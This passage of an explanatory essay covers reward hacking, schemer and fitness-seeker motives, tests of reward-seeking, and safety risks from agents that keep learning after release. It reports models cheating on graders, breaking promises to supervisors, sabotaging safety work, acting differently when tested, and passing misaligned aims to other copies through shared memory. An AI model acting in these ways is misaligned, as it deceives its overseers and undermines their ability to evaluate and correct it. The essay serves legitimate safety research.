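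OpenAI counted the words in real use, compared the scores of responses with and without them, tracked their growth in training and found them in GPT-5.5's data. It inferred that the Nerdy reward made the words more common outside that personality and that reused responses reinforced the increase. It reported no comparison with a model trained without the reward or without the reused responses, so the contribution of each is unknown. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that personality had accounted for two-thirds of them, so the fall doesn't show that the habit had weakened elsewhere.

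*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the link between a biased reward and a growing habit with a controlled experiment. The researchers gave an AI judge a preference for certain words, used its scores as the reward, and scored the same responses with an unbiased judge. On both datasets, the biased judge's scores kept rising while the unbiased judge's levelled off or fell. Some of the affected models did almost as well as before on a general benchmark, so a developer who relied on such benchmarks could miss the problem.

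It is less clear how many other overused words have a similar origin. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, review research on words such as "delve" and "intricate". They consider training on human preferences a plausible cause, but say the mechanism is still unsettled and comparable measurements of the newest models are scarce.

### How selection enlarges a small preference

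The earlier formula for RL with a KL penalty of strength β shows how a slight preference can grow. If replies with a creature word score 0.02 higher than others and β is 0.1, one round of training multiplies the odds of using one by exp(0.02/0.1), or about 1.22. A habit that appeared in 1% of replies would then appear in 1.2%.

If each round starts from the result of the last, the factors multiply. After 20 rounds, the odds have grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55:

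odds = (0.01/0.99) × e⁴ ≈ 0.55

This corresponds to a probability of about 36%. The habit grows this much only because the developer measures the penalty from the latest model each round. If the developer always measured it from the original model, the best policy would stay at 1.2%, regardless of the number of rounds.

Suppose that only 2.5% of training rewards the habit, and that the effect is averaged over all prompts. The factor per round is then e^0.005, and the habit reaches only 1.1% after 20 rounds. But it still grows, reaching 36% after 800 rounds if nothing in the other 97.5% of training discourages creature words. The 2.5% is the Nerdy personality's share of ChatGPT's responses, used here because OpenAI hasn't published its share of training.

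The real reward also applied at full strength to the Nerdy prompts, rather than being averaged in this way. Its effect on other prompts depended on what the model learned from the Nerdy ones. Suppose one pattern produces creature words with any prompt, and another produces them only with the Nerdy prompt. At first, the model follows the general pattern in 0.9% of replies and the narrow one in 0.1%. Nerdy training rewards both equally, so after 20 rounds they account for 32% and 3.6%. Without the Nerdy prompt, only the general pattern produces creature words, so the share of replies containing them rises from 0.9% to 32%.

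If the starting shares were reversed, the habit would rise from 0.1% to 3.6% without the prompt. Its final rate depends on how common the general pattern was at the start. In both cases, though, it grows by the same proportion as under the Nerdy prompt, similar to what OpenAI observed during training. In the released product, the habit grew unevenly, which suggests that other training limited it in some personalities, or that some of what the model learned applied only to playful prompts.

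### When a habit stays with its prompt

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested when a habit spreads. One of their examples was a habit of mentioning goblins. They collected replies that mentioned goblins, covering about 10,000 varied requests, and used SFT to teach the habit to two models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, and the researchers then tested the model with both that prompt and others.

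One training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. After training with it, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher with that prompt than with the others, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. The smaller model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies with the training prompt and 39.4% with other prompts.

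The researchers propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. In their account, training changes this persona if the prompt brings out something close to it, and otherwise mainly changes the behaviour tied to that prompt. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default before training. They also trained models on three other behaviours: sycophancy, cheating on coding tests and short reasoning. Habits trained under prompts further from the default stayed more contained, and the correlation between distance and containment averaged 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger one.

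Earlier training may help explain why the goblin habit spread in ChatGPT, if the Nerdy prompt keeps such a habit contained in a small model. Zhao and colleagues found that training with a persona prompt spread the habit to other prompts much more when the model had already learned it without a system prompt. After persona training alone, the habit appeared in 0.4% of replies with other prompts. After training with no system prompt, it appeared in 46.4% of those replies, and further training with the persona prompt raised this to 68.0%.

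ChatGPT may have had a similar history. It was already using creature words outside the Nerdy personality by GPT-5.1, and SFT on reused responses could have taught the habit with ordinary prompts. This would fit OpenAI's loop. However, the experiment used small models and examples that always mentioned goblins, while ChatGPT learned from a reward that only slightly favoured mentioning them.

A possible remedy is to penalise changes in the model's behaviour under its default prompt while training it with another prompt. With the helpful-assistant prompt, this KL penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% in the smaller model, without weakening the habit under the training prompt. Replaying the original model's replies worked about as well.

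Zhao and colleagues then tried the penalty in RL on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader ran a test function that the model could define, so an empty test earned full marks. After ordinary RL, the model cheated in 49.8% of its responses with the training prompt, and in 53.6% when a different prompt told it not to cheat. The new penalty reduced cheating to at most 0.2% with every prompt tested. With this penalty, the model solved 44.2% of the problems, up from 38.0% before training and close to the 45.4% it solved after ordinary RL. An ordinary KL penalty of the same strength also stopped the cheating, but the model solved only 40.7%.

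*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results in open models. Models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. Without the penalty, the cheating led to more misconduct in other tests, though not consistently.

### The behavioral selection model

The goblin calculation assumed that training strengthens whatever patterns lead to high scores. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed this idea into the behavioral selection model. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any part of an AI model's internal processing that influences the AI's actions. A pattern gains influence over the released AI model by causing actions that make training select that pattern. Its influence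 also depends on how likely it was to arise, as with the general and narrow goblin patterns.

Very different motives can cause the same well-rewarded actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen published in January 2026, describes three families:

- Fitness-seekers aim for selection itself or something close to it, such as a high reward.
- Schemers aim for selection because it will help them achieve some other, long-term goal.
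- Kludges are collections of narrower drives that together earn high rewards, such as flattering users and writing code that passes only the visible tests.

If a coding test has a loophole, all three will exploit it, so developers can't tell them apart by their training scores. They may act differently after release. If the developers offered a model real control over its own reward in a sealed computer, a reward-seeker would accept even if this led to its removal, whereas a schemer would refuse in order to stay in use.

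The goblin habit looks more like part of a kludge than a strategy for raising the model's score. The model also used creature words without the Nerdy prompt, where they earned no extra reward. If it had used them only to raise its score, it would have had no reason to use them there.

Since all three families can score equally well, other factors must determine which one training produces. Redwood Research argues that a single goal that applies to every task has an advantage, because training reinforces it in more situations than a narrow drive. Schemers also need an extra step of reasoning, from their long-term goal to the need for high scores. That step never changes what they do in training, so it might fade and leave a fitness-seeker. Critics question how much a general goal helps. Wanting to do well on a test doesn't tell a model how to write the program, so the model still has to learn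 nearly everything a kludge has to learn. Unless the goal makes the rest easier to learn, there is little reason to expect training to favour it.

### Testing for reward-seeking

Researchers can distinguish some of these motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during RL, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

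A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader was said to favour finishing the task and 9% of the time in the other case, the opposite of the pattern expected from a model that followed its developers. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, o3 also became more likely to use the programming style the grader was said to prefer, while its responses to the preferences of users and developers changed little when the grader wasn't involved.

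Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, such training raised the average influence of the grader's supposed preference from 33 points to 86. A preference for whatever the grader rewards can therefore spread across tasks much as a favourite word does, but with more serious consequences.

The o3 results don't show how the released model would behave, because the released model also had safety training. The test also can't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, since both follow the grader while it has power over them. The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a sign of a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

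### What the model leaves out

Mallen has since clarified that the behavioral selection model is meant to show why an AI's motives matter even when behaviour in training is identical. For example, cheating on a test is not enough to show that an AI is a reward-seeker. He also agreed with critics that the model omits an important influence, an AI's reflection on its own goals, which he thinks might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. He points out that people's motives owe a great deal to culture as well as to natural selection.

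Reflection could change a model's goals after release, and *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that new goals might spread between copies through shared memory or further training. A goal such as getting a high reward on the current task may not last, because it gives a model little reason to preserve that goal for the future. Even a weak long-term goal might then replace it. This is an argument about more capable systems rather than an experimental result.

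Another objection is that a model may never be in a situation where its actions have no effect on later training, because developers monitor released models and may train on their conversations. Cursor's Composer, for example, continues to learn from its users' requests every few hours after release. Critics therefore suggest that a model is more likely to learn to detect who is checking its work, and what power they have over it, than whether its training has ended.

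## 2026: agents that keep learning after release

An agent can learn without any change to its weights if it writes notes during one task and reads them before the next. Researchers call this continual learning, which means learning from a stream of experience without being retrained from scratch. The term also covers agents whose weights change while people use them, as Composer's do. In both cases, the system people use in June may behave differently from the one the developer tested in January.

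### Notes and weights

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning. At the first level, what the model reads in a session affects its later replies only until the session ends. The second adds an external store, such as a set of memory files, that the system can use in later sessions. The third changes the model's weights.

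Many well-known products had reached the second level by late 2026. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service for companies that build agents on Claude. The agents store their memories as ordinary files, which several agents can share. A log shows which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can restore an earlier version. In May 2026, Anthropic added "dreaming", a scheduled process that looks for recurring mistakes and useful methods. It reads up to 100 past sessions and builds a new, tidier memory while leaving the original intact, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. Developers can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

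ChatGPT has a similar memory feature, which in 2024 mostly saved memories when users asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, released in June 2026, that draws on many past chats in the background and revises memories as time passes. For example, a trip to Singapore first recorded as planned is later recorded as past. Users can read and correct a summary of their memories, but OpenAI notes that it may leave out some details.

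Memory is even harder to inspect in Dots, the always-on personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. At launch, users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Disconnecting an app didn't erase what the dot had already saved from it. Users could only reset the dot, which deleted all its memories, conversations and scheduled tasks.

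Fewer products are known to update weights during use. Besides Cursor, Radical Ventures names the AI company Writer, in which it has invested, and says that Writer's models periodically add recent insights to their weights. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* says that the startup Engram wants to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows the company as a long-serving employee would. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* argues that before companies routinely let a deployed model change its own weights, they need both better tools and trust that they can detect forgetting and poisoned data, and undo a bad update.

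### How far the changes can go

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded updates from unbounded ones, which can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested. Text memories are usually easier to keep within bounds, because deleting them restores the tested model. However, even a short note can change an agent's behaviour a lot, as a system prompt can.

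Changes to weights can be limited too. A LoRA adapter adds a small set of weights to a model and leaves the original weights frozen. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other US universities had a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights to get better at mathematics. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Every session started from the original weights, so the edits couldn't build up.

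Limiting the size of each update doesn't limit the total change. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests when the developer tests it, which is odds of 49 to 1, and each day of learning multiplies those odds by 0.99. The KL divergence between one day's refusal rate and the next is only about 0.000001 at first. But after 180 days, the odds are

49 × 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 8

and the model refuses only 89% of harmful requests. Its divergence from the tested version is now about 0.10. A developer who compares each version only with the previous day's would probably miss the change, so a useful limit has to measure the distance from the tested version.

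### Jobs that reward bad conduct

There are three main proposals for how an agent's values might change after release. The first is that the agent's work might change them. During post-training, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour, but after release the tasks come from customers. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* treats learning from these tasks as another phase of post-training, with the objective of doing the job well. The essay compares such agents to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales.

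The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a model that keeps learning after release could become less cautious without any bad intent. In its example, a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot updates its weights based on users' satisfaction. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. Over thousands of conversations, CodeBot learns to refuse fewer requests.

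User feedback might not correct CodeBot if it learns to give in when users object to a refusal. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object have a legitimate purpose and five are attackers. If CodeBot gives in, all 100 are satisfied, including the attackers, and the people the attackers go on to harm never rate the reply.

As an example of poor incentives, the essay cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. The essay doesn't report whether this made the agent less honest at other tasks. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety work, which is better evidence that bad incentives can affect behaviour on other tasks.

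It is unclear how much ordinary work resembles that experiment. Most jobs don't consistently reward cheating, and a developer who updates the weights can still choose the rewards and mix in safety examples. These examples restored refusals in models that had become easier to jailbreak after training on chemistry. The essay also expresses cautious optimism that better character training, which teaches a model stable values and traits, will make the assistant's character harder to override.

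### Agents that reflect on their aims

An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. People do this too when they start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians who care mainly about total welfare.

Suppose an agent has made 100 judgments about when to be blunt with customers. It notices that one simple rule fits 95 of them and saves that rule to memory. If it then follows the rule everywhere, it reverses the other five judgments and applies the rule to new situations. Those five judgments may have been mistakes or important exceptions.

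*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives several reasons to expect agents to reflect in this way:

- Their goals can conflict, as when being helpful to a user would require dishonesty.
- Developers may encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and endorse them.
- Agents may face new situations in which people have no clear preferences to follow.
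- A change in an agent's picture of the world can affect its values. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that there is no sharp boundary between one's future self and other people, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about the first and not at all about the second.

An agent with memory can save the conclusions it reaches when it reflects and act on them for months, as can any copies that share its memory. An ordinary chat model can also reflect, but its conclusions are lost when the chat ends.

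The essay supports this route with arguments and comparisons to people rather than an experiment. One objection is that agents may reflect on how to reach their goals without questioning the goals themselves. The essay argues that planning often involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, so a capable agent will already know how to question goals. But that doesn't show that it would apply the skill to its deepest values, or that it would reject them if it did. If character training has instilled those values firmly, reflection might strengthen them.

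### Spread through shared memory

The third route could turn a rare problem in one copy of an agent into a common one. Mallen argues that long-term aims are especially likely to spread, because they give an agent a reason to pass them on to other copies, for example by leaving notes for those copies to read. Mallen also says that most long-term aims that involve seeking influence are dangerous.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* adds that tests may miss such an aim because it could arise only in real use, such as during an unusually ambitious project. An aim that could also arise in testing might still be too rare to find. If one session in 100,000 produces a harmful note, a test of 2,000 sessions has a 2% chance of including one. A product with a million sessions a day would produce about ten such notes on its first day.

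A developer can stop harmful notes from spreading without catching every one, as long as each leads to fewer than one new note on average. If every harmful note leads other copies to write an average of 1.2 more before the system deletes it, ten notes become about 380 after 20 rounds. If regular cleaning removes a quarter of the new notes, the average falls to 0.9, and only about one note is left after 20 rounds.

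Odd behaviour has already spread in some cases, though not through a shared memory bank. Redwood Research cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and attributes this to spread through the internet. The writer Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuaded users to bring them up in other chats and share prompts that would recreate them. Both cases show that a persona can spread without any change to the weights. Grok's behaviour was public and easy to notice, but the greatest danger would come from an agent that hides its aims.

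Redwood Research considered spread during use the most plausible near-term way for an AI to become consistently opposed to its developers. But it judged this quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. Of the company safety reports it compared, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed the risk.

Critics also question whether dangerous aims would spread better than other habits. Notes that help an agent right away may be copied more often than notes that serve a long-term plan, and it is hard to turn a well-behaved model into a schemer with text alone. If so, shared memories are more likely to spread careless work or ways to cheat on tests than dangerous aims, at least at first. This objection is weaker for memories that people can't read and for shared weight updates.

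### What a few researchers expect

A small survey in 2026 asked AI safety researchers about these risks. Ten people replied, including Mallen, and one of them asked for their answers not to appear in the results. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will agents that learn continually be widespread within three years? | 5 of 7 put the chance below 50%, including 3 who put it below 30% |
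| Will the first transformative AIs learn continually? | 4 of 6 put the chance above 50% |
| Will continual learners based on language models reflect on their goals? | 8 of 9 expected this |
| Will reflection cause significant goal drift in early transformative AIs that learn continually? | 3 of 7 expected this |

Transformative AI here means AI that can do most full-time jobs, or work that accounts for more than half of all wages. The survey counted an agent as an effective continual learner only if it gained lasting new abilities efficiently without losing old ones. Someone could therefore doubt that such agents will soon be widespread, even though ChatGPT already has a memory.

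The sample is far too small to represent the field, and some of the respondents work on these risks. Their highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart on each of the three forecasting questions. The gap between the last two results in the table is more informative because it shows that some researchers expect agents to reflect on their goals without changing them much.

### Why a test before release expires

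Pacchiardi and colleagues write the probability of a reply y to a request x as

p(y | z, x)

where z is the system's internal state, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system, z never changes, so a test result still applies months later if the requests are similar. In a system that learns, each request, reply and reaction can change z. Every user's copy can also end up with a different z, so there may no longer be a single system to test.

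Average scores can hide differences between copies of an agent. Suppose 1,000 customers each have their own copy. After six months, 990 copies still refuse 98% of harmful requests, but ten refuse only 20%. The average refusal rate is 97.2%, less than one percentage point below the original 98%. If the developer tests 100 copies chosen at random, there is about a 35% chance that the sample includes none of the ten.

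Developers can give an agent artificial memories before release to imitate months of use. But real memories build on one another, as when an agent saves a lesson in March, applies it in April and draws a broader lesson from the result in May. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that it would probably be impractical to reproduce such a chain before release. Continual learning can also weaken the protection gained by filtering pretraining data. A test might correctly show that a model knows little about dangerous biology, but the model could learn the missing material later. An attacker could supply this material a piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a single suspicious dataset.

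An agent's behaviour can change without an attack. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of CodeBot learning about software exploits from security researchers with legitimate questions. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more cautiously during them. Testing it more often could then make the results less reliable, because each test gives it another example to learn from.

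### Testing over time and by user

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system changes as it learns, instead of testing a single version. Before release, testers would put many copies through long simulated histories with different users, some friendly and some hostile. At regular intervals, they would switch off learning so that the copies couldn't learn from the tests, measure each copy's abilities and habits, and then let it continue.

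The results would then be used to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change. For example, it might estimate the chance that a copy's refusal rate will fall below 90% within the next 50 sessions. The proposal includes no experiment. The closest result it cites is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within one context.

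Predictions could fail if small differences between copies grow quickly. If the difference between two copies starts at size d and doubles every session, after t sessions it is

d × 2ᵗ

A difference of 0.001 grows to about 1 after ten sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely gives the monitor only about three more sessions of useful prediction. Weather forecasters can't predict the weather on a particular day months ahead for the same reason.

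A system can also have several stable end states, called attractors. Suppose an agent either checks with the user before deleting files or deletes them straight away, depending on which its notes record more often, and then adds a note about what it did. If 60% of the notes record checking, it checks every time, and that share rises towards 100%. If the share starts at 40%, it falls towards zero. Testers who started every trial at 60% would see only agents that check, however many trials they ran.

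Developers could avoid both problems through their choice of learning method. For example, if each session shrinks the difference between two copies by a fifth, about 11% of it is left after ten sessions. Similarly, for repeated retraining to settle down, each round has to shrink the remaining distance. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, and pausing or reversing its learning when the monitor can no longer predict it.

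The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes rules for regulators to apply to developers. Developers would have to keep a system within a set distance of the tested version or test it again. They would also have to log what it learned, separate the parts that can change from the parts that keep it safe, and give regulators continuous access instead of a single report. None of these ideas is fully developed, and separating the parts may be especially hard because networks use the same weights for many purposes.

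It also suggests checking whether the internal features behind refusals survive each update, which could be faster than testing thousands of prompts. But Guo and colleagues found that a model can keep its signal for refusing and still comply, because its signal for complying has become stronger. A monitor would need to track both signals and still test the model's replies.

### Correction on the job

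Continual learning could also make agents safer, because developers and users could correct mistakes as they appear. Netflix's agents, for instance, carry over corrections people make during a conversation, so staff needn't update prompts by hand. The Japanese company Rakuten says that memory reduced its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, with costs down 27% and delays down 34%. Anthropic published these figures to promote its product, without the original error rate or details of the comparison. Memory may prevent repeated mistakes in some jobs, but it's unclear from these figures how much it would help elsewhere.

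The same approach could maintain an agent's values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model whose weights change a small amount of character training every day before it returns to users. In the earlier example, each day of use multiplied the odds of refusing a harmful request by 0.99, which lowers their logarithm by about 0.01. Suppose daily training then closes a tenth of the gap from the tested version. If g is the gap in log-odds, each day gives

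g(t+1) = 0.9 × (g(t) + 0.01)

The gap settles at 0.09 and the refusal rate at about 97.8%. In this example, regular training limits a drift that would otherwise continue indefinitely, even though each correction is small. Real training may not work so neatly, and according to the essay, a method that is good at teaching new skills may not be equally good at maintaining values.

When an agent's memories are readable, developers can also look for harmful changes before they affect many tasks. If they find a note with instructions to skip safety checks in an Anthropic memory store, they can use the log to identify the session it came from, then delete the note or restore an earlier version. Developers have no equally reliable way to remove one lesson from a model's weights. An honest agent with a long memory could also explain its past decisions better than current models, which often lose access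 to their earlier reasoning.

Readable text has a drawback too, since an agent whose whole character is in a few files is easy to copy. It could start new copies of itself by giving those files to another model, without stealing any weights. The essay still describes unreadable shared memories as the greater danger, because developers could not see what was spreading.
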